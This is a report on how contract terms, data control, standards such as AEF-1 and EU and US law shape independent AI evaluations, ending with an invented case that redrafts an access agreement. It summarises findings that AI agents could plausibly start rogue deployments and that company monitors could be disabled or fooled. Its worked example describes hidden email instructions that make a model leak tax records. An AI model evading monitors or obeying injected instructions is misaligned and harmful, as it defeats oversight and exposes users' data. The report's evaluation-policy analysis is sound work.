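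Readers often do not learn about the contract terms. In a study of 268 published trials with accessible agreements, 197 of the papers did not mention the agreement. In 18 cases, the paper suggested that the authors had been free to publish, but the protocol contained a restriction. Some of those authors may have negotiated better terms later, as Sievenpiper did. Others may have misunderstood their contract or misdescribed it.

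A Coca-Cola-funded paper from the University of South Carolina had the same problem. It described its funding as "an unrestricted research grant", but the university's director of research compliance had written that the project ran under a research agreement and was not unrestricted. He considered the agreement typical for industry and saw nothing improper in it. Readers of the paper would still not have known that the company had a say in the work.

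A company can also influence a manuscript without invoking any contract term, because an employee who helps write the discussion section can soften a sentence. In the trials that Kasenda and colleagues followed, two-thirds of the papers had at least one company employee as a co-author, including 14 of the 37 papers whose authors reported unrestricted publication rights.

### Publication rights without the data

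The outside academics who worked with Meta on studies of the 2020 US election were in a position closer to that of an AI evaluator. They had strong publication rights, but Meta held the data. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project for three years, sat through more than 500 hours of meetings and interviewed people on both sides. He described what he saw in the journal *Science* and in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

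The outside academics had excellent terms by the standards of the medical contracts. They controlled the design of the studies, the interpretation of the results and the framing of the papers. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds. Its staff outside the research team were not supposed to see the first results until a few weeks before publication, which left executives little time to react to bad results.

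Meta wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not think other companies and universities should copy it.

His reservations were about steps before a manuscript exists. The academics never had the raw data on individual users. They checked code and watched Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen. They could test changes such as a chronological feed, but Meta would not let them invent new features that might reduce polarisation, and a publication clause does not help with an experiment that the company never allows.

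Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. He saw one example. Academics working on one paper wanted data on who followed whom, and Meta said no. After *Science* had accepted the paper, one of them regretted not having the data, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have provided network data. Another team on the project was already using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was a lack of candour or a misunderstanding.

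Meta also influenced which results came out first. The project planned 17 papers, and the first four, published in July 2023, mostly reported small effects or none on people's political attitudes. Meta's researchers had recommended starting with these experiments and had told Wagner that they expected them to show the smallest effects. They may have had an innocent reason, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to place in a leading journal, and the academics agreed to the order. But many of the first headlines suggested that Facebook was not the problem.

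Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, presented the results as further evidence that Meta's platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought that some of Clegg's claims went beyond the papers. Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers appeared and held it back only after the lead academics objected. The academics' terms, as far as Wagner describes them, gave them no way to correct the statement.

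Columbia Journalism Review reported that, according to Wagner and several of the project's researchers, Meta had provided virtually all the data they requested and had not tried to influence the research. The University of Wisconsin–Madison quotes Wagner's harsher judgement that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers". Both accounts can be true, because a company can grant nearly every request and still benefit from what outsiders did not know to request.

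Wagner's account is unusually good evidence of how control over data works in practice. But it is one person's view of one project, with no similar project for comparison, and it does not show that the published findings would have been different if the academics had held the data themselves.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In its May 2026 report, METR describes what it chose not to write, an account that the medical studies lack. METR assessed whether, from 16 February to 16 March 2026, AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information on how it used and monitored them.

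No company could veto the public report, but each first received a private report and decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. A company could leave the project for any reason until it approved the use of its information, and METR would not tell the public that the company had left.

Letting companies exit silently creates the same blind spot as the first Danish sample. Suppose five companies had joined, and the one with the weakest monitoring had left after reading its private report. The public report would have covered only the other four, and outsiders would not have known to ask about the fifth. There is no sign that this happened, but the design would have hidden it. METR offered the option because it needed companies to agree to an untested process, and some might have refused without it.

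METR writes that the companies used their power over non-public information to have a number of interesting details removed, all of which supported its main claims. It told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that this judgement was subjective. Readers therefore don't know how much supporting evidence the companies removed, or which company removed it.

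METR's need for good working relations with the companies also affected choices that no contract clause required. METR left out some weak claims that were unflattering to the companies, set a high bar for contesting redactions, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on safety or capabilities.

The decision about comparisons may matter most to readers. METR found that the companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. Someone deciding which developer to trust would want to know whose monitors were worst. Without that comparison, a finding that is unfavourable to one company becomes a finding about the industry, and readers can't tell which company it concerns.

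METR says it still stands by its claims and conclusions, though it adds that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Its willingness to publish unflattering findings is some reason to believe it. The report concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, which reflects poorly on four companies whose cooperation METR needs. METR also named Anthropic when it reported that one of its researchers had spent weeks inside the company and had disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. It added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

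But METR is judging its own restraint, and outsiders cannot compare the private reports with the public one. An evaluator that had softened a finding too much might honestly believe it had left out only weak claims. METR's candour about this counts in its favour, but it does not show how much the companies' cooperation affected the public report.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its donors, argues for accepting such terms. METR argues that its deep access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. For example, it found that agents could not have hidden a sizeable rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company. An evaluator who was completely free to publish but had no access to internal models could not have reached that conclusion. METR lost some evidence and precision under the terms, but they also made its central finding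 possible.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

The percentages from medicine do not apply to AI contracts, because they describe drug companies and hospitals, mostly 13 or more years ago. Nobody has a comparable sample of AI contracts. Ethics committees hold trial protocols regardless of the sponsor's wishes, and freedom of information laws gave access to some of those files, but AI evaluations usually have no such archive. Even if every contract were public, four developers and a handful of evaluators would be too few for statistics like those Kasenda and colleagues produced.

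The ambiguity of the clauses probably does carry over to AI contracts. If trained investigators could not tell a right to review from a right to forbid publication in hundreds of protocols, an AI lab should not assume that its own contract is clear. Coca-Cola's contracts are a reason to read the termination clause as carefully as the publication clause. A developer that can close an account, recall its data and end a project without needing a reason can prevent a finding and still truthfully say that it never blocks papers.

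AI differs most from medicine in who controls the data. The hospital that treats the patients in a drug trial normally keeps their records. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* argues that platforms differ from drug, tobacco and food companies because platforms have exclusive access to the data, whereas academics can often generate their own data on those industries' products. AI developers have the same exclusive control over internal models, training records and monitoring logs. For research that depends on these, the Meta project is a better guide than any drug trial, and an evaluator needs the right to request data and report refusals as much as the right to publish.

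Researchers can study a publicly available model, like a soft drink, without a contract with the company that makes it. If a developer persuaded one lab to drop a paper on how often its public chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, another lab could repeat the test within days, for a small fraction of the cost of a clinical trial. Suppressing the paper would therefore do little to keep the result from being published, but only as long as the developer lets critics keep their accounts. Researchers have already reported account suspensions during safety testing.

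AI developers also have stronger reasons for secrecy than Coca-Cola had, because some of what evaluators see could help attackers or competitors. A redaction is therefore not always a sign of suppression. Anthropic removed a good deal from METR's November assessment but nothing from the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, although it could have vetoed that review. The October reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight, so they had less sensitive information to disclose.

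Dependence on a few companies may be a bigger problem in AI than in medicine. A cardiologist who falls out with one drug company can work with others or with a public funder. An evaluator of frontier models has only a few developers to work with, and no public funder can give it access to their internal systems. Better contract terms can make the effects of this dependence easier to see, though they will not remove it. For example, an evaluator could announce each assessment before it begins, so that a company could not withdraw unnoticed, and publish the number of passages each company removed.

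## University rules, evaluator standards and laws that limit the terms

A researcher has a better chance of getting a developer to drop a clause if an existing rule forbids the researcher to sign it. University policies are the most useful rules of this kind because a professor usually cannot waive them. Evaluators have agreed on standards for their own work, but developers are free to ignore them. Few laws deal directly with research contracts. The firmest legal limits are European, though a US export rule can burden a university that accepts a sponsor's veto.

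### University limits on review and delay

Many research universities publish the terms they will accept from a company. The University of California has a principle that agreements with outsiders must not stop its researchers from publishing their methods and results in good time. Stanford and MIT set limits, in days, on how long publication can be delayed, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives similar guidance to the institutions it funds. In the UK, the Intellectual Property Office publishes the Lambert model agreements, a set of template contracts for universities and companies.

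| Source | Time allowed | What the sponsor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's policy on openness in research | Up to 90 days | Comment on the manuscript or protect a patent |
| MIT's standard research agreement | 30 days, which MIT may extend by 60 for a patent filing | Identify inventions and its own confidential information |
| NIH guidance | 30 to 60 days | File for a patent |
| Lambert model agreements | The parties fill in the number | Delay a paper for a patent, or keep its own confidential background material out |

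None of these gives the sponsor a veto over conclusions. Stanford also refuses the 90-day delay if it has reason to expect at the outset that the sponsor will try to suppress the work or change its substance. Under the Lambert templates, a university may publish if the sponsor does not object within the agreed period. A lab can cite that wording when a developer's draft contract requires written approval but has no provision for what happens if the developer doesn't reply.

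The approval clause in OpenAI's published supplier terms would fail all four tests, since it sets no deadline and states no grounds for refusal. A redaction right is harder to judge. MIT's wording protects information that came from the sponsor, so a developer could remove a description of its training methods but not the lab's own measurements. If the contract also defines a model's outputs as the developer's confidential information, the developer could remove the measurements too. The contracts office therefore has to read the definition of confidential information together with the publication clause.

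A university policy protects only work contracted through the university. It does little for a student who accepts an online agreement to get API credits, or for a professor who signs a paid consulting contract with a developer in their own name. A nonprofit evaluator has no such policy unless it writes one. Researchers outside universities can at least cite guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which tells authors to avoid agreements that interfere with their access to a study's data or their freedom to publish. The guidance is for medical journals, but a developer's lawyers will probably recognise it.

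### How a veto can cost a lab its export-control exclusion

Export controls give US universities another reason to refuse a veto. The government restricts exports of certain technology, and sharing it with a foreign national inside the US counts as an export to that person's country. A lab with foreign students could therefore need a licence to discuss such technology in a meeting. Universities mostly avoid this through an exclusion for fundamental research. The Commerce Department defines fundamental research as research whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

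The regulations allow a sponsor two kinds of review. It may check that a paper won't damage patent rights, as long as this causes only a temporary delay. It may also check that the paper doesn't accidentally reveal proprietary information that the sponsor supplied. A right to approve the paper's conclusions goes beyond both. A lab that grants a developer this right can no longer show that it is free to publish, so it probably loses the exclusion for that project, at least until the developer approves the conclusions.

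Suppose a US lab is studying whether an unreleased model can write software that breaks into computer networks, and one of its doctoral students is a Chinese citizen. The student can work with the results like anyone else if the lab is free to publish them. If the developer can veto publication, the university must first work out whether any of the results are controlled technology and whether sending them to China would require a licence, and it might have to keep the student out of the project in the meantime.

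Most AI safety papers would not need a licence even without the exclusion. A measurement of how often a chatbot flatters its users, for example, is not on any control list, so losing the exclusion would only mean extra paperwork. The risk of a ban is greater for work on cyber attacks, pathogens and nuclear technology, where developers also most want to control publication.

The export-control exclusion covers what the research produces, but not controlled material that the developer hands over, such as an unpublished technical process. An informal promise can also forfeit the exclusion. A professor who assures a developer by email that the lab won't publish without the developer's agreement has accepted a restriction, even if the signed contract contains no veto. Export control is therefore a good argument against a veto clause in a negotiation. The researcher can say that the university's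 compliance office won't allow the clause, which is less awkward than telling a funder that they don't trust it.

### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

Outside universities, the main document to cite is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation groups, published it on 4 December 2025. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the Forum's eight founding members included METR, Transluce, the research institute RAND and a Princeton University project, and that the European AI Office has endorsed AEF-1's key provisions. Evaluators can quote this endorsement to a developer, but it does not make the standard law.

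AEF-1 comes with a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. The table lists the standard's main requirements, as described in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) and by a critic of the standard. The last column gives examples, inferred from the requirements, of contract terms that each one could help an evaluator resist.

| Requirement | Minimum condition | Term it helps to resist |
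|---|---|---|
| Technical access | Open-ended queries to the model, and ideally access to its internal workings | A fixed list of prompts that the developer has approved |
| Computing | Enough for repeated and exploratory tests | A credit allowance that covers one run |
| Time | Enough for a thorough assessment | Access that ends days after it begins |
| Analytic autonomy | The evaluator controls scope, methods and the presentation of results | A right to approve or rewrite conclusions |
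| Freedom from control | The developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | A seat on the evaluator's board |
| Conflicts of interest | The evaluator discloses them clearly | A ban on naming the funder |
| Transparency | The evaluator explains its methods | A ban on describing how it ran the tests |

The first three requirements matter as much as the fourth for reporting an unfavourable finding. An evaluator with full control over its wording still cannot report a rare failure if it had only enough time or credits to run each test once. What counts as "enough" is a matter of judgement, so an evaluator would do better to agree a number of days and an amount of computing than to write AEF-1 into the contract and argue later about what is enough.

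AEF-1 does not appear to rule out heavy redaction, since METR completed the checklist for its heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic. An evaluator who wants to limit redactions therefore needs a separate clause.

The harshest published criticism of AEF-1 concerns conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that evaluation staff need only say whether they "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

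Bak-Coleman gives two examples. One member of METR's team for the November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the AEF-1 checklist for that report doesn't mention his earlier job. Neither case is evidence that anyone softened a finding. Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures page, so METR was more open than the checklist required. That is to METR's credit, but it also supports the criticism, because a less scrupulous evaluator could have answered "No" and disclosed nothing more.

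Another gap is that AEF-1 doesn't expressly bar a rival of the developer under assessment from controlling the evaluator. It does bar control by the developer itself, and it requires the evaluator to disclose a rival's shareholding. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panellist with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

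Bak-Coleman compares AEF-1's 19 pages unfavourably with the medical editors' policy on conflicts, which takes about one. The comparison is a little unfair, since AEF-1 also has to cover access, computing and time, which a medical journal can leave to others. But he is right that AEF-1 cannot remove an evaluator's hope of being invited back, a pressure that METR has acknowledged. His earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), also argues that many of the Forum's members depend on the same circle of philanthropic funders and share staff with the industry. An evaluator that refuses company money to stay independent may still have a donor with a stake in AI companies, which a careful reader would also want to know.

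Adan and colleagues point out another weakness, which affects groups that can't get access to models. AEF-1 assumes that an evaluator has enough access to be assessed. Their study of 12 African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 asked who controlled the design of the tests and who controlled the computing, money and model access behind them. Groups that controlled only the design never had more than partial independence. The study scored a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own for the funded period, but a developer's credits as only partly the evaluator's, because the developer can withdraw them. The sample is small, and the conclusion follows partly from how the projects were scored, but the distinction is useful for anyone comparing a $10,000 grant with $10,000 in credits.

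### What METR, Transluce and the Forum ask for

In September 2026, when several developers promised to let evaluators work inside their companies, the AI Evaluator Forum issued further conditions in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 200 people have signed. Under these conditions, evaluators should keep full editorial control and accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings. A frontier developer should not own or govern an evaluator, or have "other significant commercial business" with it. Developers should also bring in several evaluators and let them explain publicly where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.

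The signatories, more than 200 people in the field, also want evaluators to disclose their methods, their findings, the nature of their access and the broader terms of the work. If a contract makes its own terms confidential, a researcher can quote the last of these conditions, because the signatories don't consider an embedded evaluation credible when its terms are secret.

METR is funded by donations, and its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. It presents its right to tell readers about Anthropic's redactions as part of its published approach to transparency. A smaller evaluator can also publish its conditions, at no cost, before it needs them. A developer may find it easier to accept a general policy than a demand that seems accusatory.

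Evaluators do not always get the terms set out in their published principles. Transluce's *Governance* page describes the nonprofit as the Forum's founder and chair and links to Transluce's own independence and transparency policy. In its pilot with OpenAI, Transluce took no fee and kept control of its wording, as the letter recommends. But it accepted a ban on publishing results about internal-only models, which is hard to reconcile with a call for transparency about findings. If the Forum's chair could not get full transparency from OpenAI, a less prominent group probably can't either. Such a group can still ask for the terms Transluce did get, including the right to report requests that OpenAI refused.

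### Where developers and evaluators disagree

Developers have published their own views on outside assessment. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, set out its members' practices, which it describes as current and emerging practice, not a standard. OpenAI published its own document on 22 September 2026. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the document lists four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work.

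| Question | Evaluators' position | Developers' position |
|---|---|---|
| How much access? | Open-ended queries at least, and ideally the model's internal workings | Frontier Model Forum: "only the minimum information necessary" |
| Who chooses the subject? | The evaluator controls scope and methods | Frontier Model Forum: developers choose the times and depths of assessment. OpenAI: four priority areas |
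| Who is independent? | A body that the developer neither owns nor governs | Frontier Model Forum: sometimes also a sufficiently separate internal team |
| Who controls publication? | The evaluator has full editorial control | Frontier Model Forum: no stated right to publish. OpenAI: time to fix problems first, and requests for redactions |
| Are the terms public? | Yes, in broad outline | Frontier Model Forum: assessors must keep to confidentiality agreements |

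The Frontier Model Forum and evaluators differ most over the purpose of the work. The Forum mainly describes a service to the developer, in which outsiders check its reasoning, try other methods or add expertise it lacks. Such an assessment can succeed unpublished, because it is meant to improve the developer's decision. Evaluators also want to inform the public, which requires a right to publish. A contract on the Forum's model may therefore give researchers "independence of judgment", which the Forum lists as a feature of good assessments, without permission to disclose their conclusions.

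Developers and assessors also begin from different assumptions about access. If a developer shares only what it thinks an assessor needs, the assessor has to know what to request, and the Meta election project showed how much outsiders can miss that way. Developers' concern about sharing is reasonable for model weights, because a thief could run a stolen model without its safeguards, but it is weaker for information such as a list of the internal tests a company has run.

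OpenAI's 2026 principles are closer to the evaluators' position. OpenAI wants assessors to be able to "reach their own conclusions about the effectiveness of our safeguards". It also invites them to examine whether its training methods reward deception and whether its staff followed the conditions in a safety case (a structured argument that the company is managing a risk adequately). It would be unlikely to invite these questions if it wanted only favorable reports.

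OpenAI's request for time to fix problems before publication is reasonable when attackers could exploit them. Evaluators could accept a fixed maximum delay for such flaws but refuse any delay for conclusions about a model's general behaviour or a company's safety claims, because these conclusions give attackers little help.

Developers and evaluators have moved closer on conflicts of interest. OpenAI's November protocols for embedded assessments include cooling-off periods, which require a gap between a person's work for a company and their work assessing it. Bak-Coleman found AEF-1 weakest on conflicts of interest, so evaluators might borrow from OpenAI's rules.

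### Which legal duties are binding

Developers have made several public promises about outside evaluation that nobody can enforce in court. For example, Anthropic cites its signature on the White House Accord, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) summarizes US state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans on outside assessment, but a researcher cannot rely on a proposal when refusing a contract clause. The table separates the rules that already bind companies from those they chose to accept.

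| Rule | Force | What it offers an outside researcher |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding on developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU | No personal right of access, but the Commission can appoint outside experts |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary to sign | Free access for selected evaluators, protection from retaliation and a limit on delay |
| EU Digital Services Act | Binding on online services, but only very large platforms and search engines must give researchers access | Access to platform data through a regulator |
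| EU Whistleblower Directive | Binding through national laws | Protection for many people who work for contractors and suppliers |
| California's SB 53 | Binding on frontier developers | No whistleblower protection unless the developer employs the researcher |
| US trade secret and securities rules | Binding | Protection for some confidential reports to officials |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | No right that the researcher can enforce |

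#### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", meaning dangers on the scale of a mass-casualty attack or loss of control over a model. Developers can show compliance by following a Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on evaluators, and Meta refused to sign.

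Signatories to the Code promise to have qualified independent evaluators assess a model's systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. The two main exceptions are when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, and when the developer made a reasonable effort to find qualified evaluators and failed. Evaluators must have expertise and good security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets, so the Code accepts NDAs as a normal part of the work.

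The rules for models already on the market are more useful in a negotiation. Signatories to the Code promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning where available, and a version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to train on the evaluators' prompts and results without permission. This gives a recipient a good argument against a credit programme that claims a licence to train on everything they send, at least if the recipient is evaluating systemic risks under the Code.

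Signatories must not retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the developer's published procedure for reporting flaws. The procedure may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings, except in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

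This is the clearest limit on delay that any major developer has publicly accepted, and it is shorter than the 90 days that Stanford allows. A researcher can reasonably ask why a private contract should allow a developer more time than it has already accepted in the Code. But the limit protects only evaluators to whom the developer has given access under the Code. It also covers only systemic risks, so a study of biased hiring advice would probably fall outside it. The developer publishes the criteria for choosing evaluators and decides how many are adequate.

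A researcher cannot sue a developer for breaking the Code. The Commission enforces the Act, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that ignores the Code has to show in some other way that it meets its legal duties. A researcher who thinks a signatory has blocked a finding can complain to the Commission's AI Office but cannot require it to act.

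The Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself, for example when a developer has supplied insufficient information, and appoint independent experts to do the work. A developer that refuses access risks a fine. The experts can start without the developer's consent, so this is the only route in the table that gives access to a frontier model without a bilateral contract. They would still have confidentiality duties under the Act, and the Commission would decide what to publish. The AI Office has also held a workshop on how to judge whether an outside evaluator is independent and qualified, and published the results as the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

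#### Data access under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a stronger right to data, but mostly from social media and search engines. Under Article 40, a researcher applies to a national regulator for data held by a very large platform. If the regulator approves, the platform has to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results free of charge. The procedure for non-public data has operated since October 2025.

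Unlike the usual contract, this arrangement prevents the company from choosing a friendly applicant and requires the researcher to publish, which an NDA would forbid. The Act also limits what a platform can write into its ordinary terms. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. Among other things, it objected that X's terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from collecting that data independently.

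This right of access covers only platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has formally designated. OpenAI has reported about 120 million such users for ChatGPT's search feature, and the Commission's current list shows whether it has been designated. Even for a designated AI service, the right concerns only systemic risks that arise from the service in the EU. It could help someone study a chatbot's answers to voters before an election, but it is unlikely to provide access to an unreleased model or a company's training records.

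#### Whistleblower laws and researchers' NDAs

Researchers worry most about an NDA when they discover something dangerous that the developer won't disclose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees in this situation. A frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to stop a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and it may not punish the employee for reporting it.

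The law defines a covered employee as someone the developer employs to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. An embedded assessor may do the same work alongside these employees but works for METR or Apollo Research, so the protection probably doesn't apply. A university researcher with early access fits the definition even less. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, included contractors and unpaid advisers, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

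SB 53 protects an employee who tells the attorney general about a dangerous model, but not one who tells an outside evaluator such as METR, unless another law applies. Evaluators who interview staff should make this clear to them. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not require developers to hire outside evaluators or to let those evaluators publish.

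The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives any individual immunity from trade secret claims for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Securities and Exchange Commission forbids anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from telling its staff about a possible violation of securities law. If an assessor found that a developer had lied to investors about a safety test, the developer could not lawfully use an NDA to stop the assessor from telling the commission.

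Neither rule allows the assessor to tell the public, and neither helps if a model is dangerous but the company has broken no law. Also, the first rule deals with trade secret claims and may not settle a claim for breach of contract. A court might refuse to enforce an NDA that hid a serious public danger, but researchers should not rely on that possibility when deciding whether to sign one.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers self-employed people, volunteers and people supervised by a contractor or supplier, as long as they learned of the breach through their work. Since August 2026, it has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. A person who follows the directive's rules is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and a contract cannot remove this protection. Before going public, a person must normally report to the authorities and wait for them to act, unless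 there is an imminent danger to the public or a risk of retaliation.

An assessor who works for a Paris nonprofit under contract to a developer would probably qualify for protection under the directive. The directive is much less certain to help the same person working in San Francisco under a contract governed by Californian law. A researcher who tests a public model from a university office, with no contract beyond the online terms, may not count as having learned of a breach in a work-related setting that the directive covers. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, specialists at a workshop called for legal protections for evaluators.

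Until such a law exists, an outside researcher in the US needs a written exception in the NDA that lets them report serious risks confidentially to named public bodies, whether or not the developer has broken a law. Developers have little legitimate reason to refuse, since officials can keep trade secrets confidential and the developers' own employees already have a similar right.

### Pooled funding

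If several developers paid into one fund, and the fund chose the researchers, no single company could reward or punish a particular lab. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund of this kind, the AI Assessment Fund, in which frontier developers would pool their money. The Frontier Model Forum would convene its founding members and provide the first share of the capital. The plan argues that philanthropy, which has filled the gap so far, is unpredictable and too small.

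The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit evaluators as well as fund them. The paper objects to a system in which developers either test their own models or choose the company that tests them. Accreditation could make it harder for a developer to reject a known critic as unqualified, but it could also exclude newcomers if established evaluators write the entry requirements.

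Developers have already pooled money on a small scale. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropic donors to set up the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million for outside research. The Health Effects Institute in the US is a better guide to how such a fund might handle unwelcome results. It has studied air pollution since 1980 with money from the Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Its own committees choose and review the research, and it publishes all the results.

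In the late 1990s, industry groups challenged two large studies that linked air pollution to earlier deaths, partly because outsiders couldn't see the underlying data. The institute arranged for a separate team to reanalyse the data in confidence. In 2000, it published the team's report, which largely confirmed the original findings. Carmakers paid about half of the institute's budget but could not stop a result that supported stricter pollution rules. The case shows that research funded by pooled industry money can produce findings unfavourable to the funders, though it does not prove that the design always works.

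The institute's public funding probably helped, because the institute could survive if some carmakers left. A fund that only AI developers paid for would be more fragile, especially if their own industry body ran it. There are so few frontier developers that losing one might remove much of the budget. Pooling could also increase the pressure on researchers, because a lab that offends the only fund may no longer be able to apply to another developer, as it can today. These risks would be smaller with multi-year contributions that companies cannot cancel, a board without a developer majority and some public or philanthropic money.

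Pooled money also does not remove the hardest terms. METR takes no payment from developers, but it still had to sign NDAs and accept vetoes to see unreleased models and internal records. This suggests that those terms come from the developers' control of access and would remain under outside funding. A fund would help most with research on public models, where it could buy API access at the normal price and give it to critics, who would still have to follow each developer's usage policy.

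A fund could do more if it negotiated access as well as handing out money. Each contributor would sign one standard agreement covering every researcher the fund selected, with a fixed review period, a narrow definition of confidential information and a ban on vetoes. A single research lab has little leverage over a developer, but a fund could refuse a bad clause on behalf of all the labs. Developers would also benefit, because they would negotiate one contract instead of dozens. However, they would have to give up choosing who examines them, which they have not agreed to do in any of their voluntary commitments so far.

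## Testing and redrafting an agreement: a worked example

Clauses that each look reasonable can together block a paper. An invented case shows how this happens and what a team could change before signing.

### The case and the draft agreement

A developer offers a university team $50,000 in API credits and access to an unreleased model that reads and answers email. One of the model's safeguards is meant to stop it from following instructions that a stranger hides in a message, such as "forward the user's tax records to this address". The team writes 1,000 test emails containing hidden instructions, and the model follows the instructions in 300 of them.

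A failure rate of 30% in 1,000 trials has a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 33%, so bad luck cannot explain the result. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends five such emails has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

On 1 March 2027, the team reports the fault and sends its manuscript to the developer. The developer plans to release the model on 3 May. The draft agreement contains six clauses that affect the paper.

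| Clause | What the draft says |
|---|---|
| Review | The developer has 45 days to review a manuscript |
| Patents | The developer may delay publication by "a further 60 days" to consider patent protection |
| Faults | The team may not publish a fault until the developer has fixed it |
| Confidentiality | All results are the developer's confidential information, and the team needs written consent to disclose them |
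| Test data | The developer owns the test emails, transcripts and scores |
| Termination | The developer may end access and cancel credits at any time, and the team must then return all confidential information |

### When the team could publish

The words "a further 60 days" most naturally mean that the patent delay starts when the review ends. Together, the two periods would then last 105 days, longer than Stanford or MIT would normally allow, and end on 14 June, six weeks after the release. The team could argue that both periods start on 1 March, in which case it could publish when the longer one ends on 30 April, the Friday before the release.

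The patent delay still applies even though the team's measurement is not an invention, because the draft lets the developer use the 60 days to "consider" a patent, whether or not the developer finds anything to patent.

The hold for unfixed faults can push either date back. If the developer takes *F* days to fix the fault, the total delay is 105 + *F* days when the three periods run one after another. When they all start on 1 March, it is 60 days or *F* days, whichever is longer.

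| Time to fix the fault | Delays one after another | Delays together |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at once | 14 June 2027 | 30 April 2027 |
| 30 days | 14 July 2027 | 30 April 2027 |
| 120 days | 12 October 2027 | 29 June 2027 |
| 365 days | 13 June 2028 | 29 February 2028 |
| Never | No date | No date |

The draft sets no maximum for *F*, so there is no latest date. It also doesn't say what counts as fixed or who decides. Suppose the developer's engineers cut the failure rate to 5%. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who sends five emails still has a 23% chance of success, so the developer could reasonably say the work isn't finished. If "fixed" means the safeguard never fails, no test can prove that it is fixed. Even 1,000 new trials without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

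A court might decide that the developer has to fix the fault within a reasonable time, but the team would have to sue to find out.

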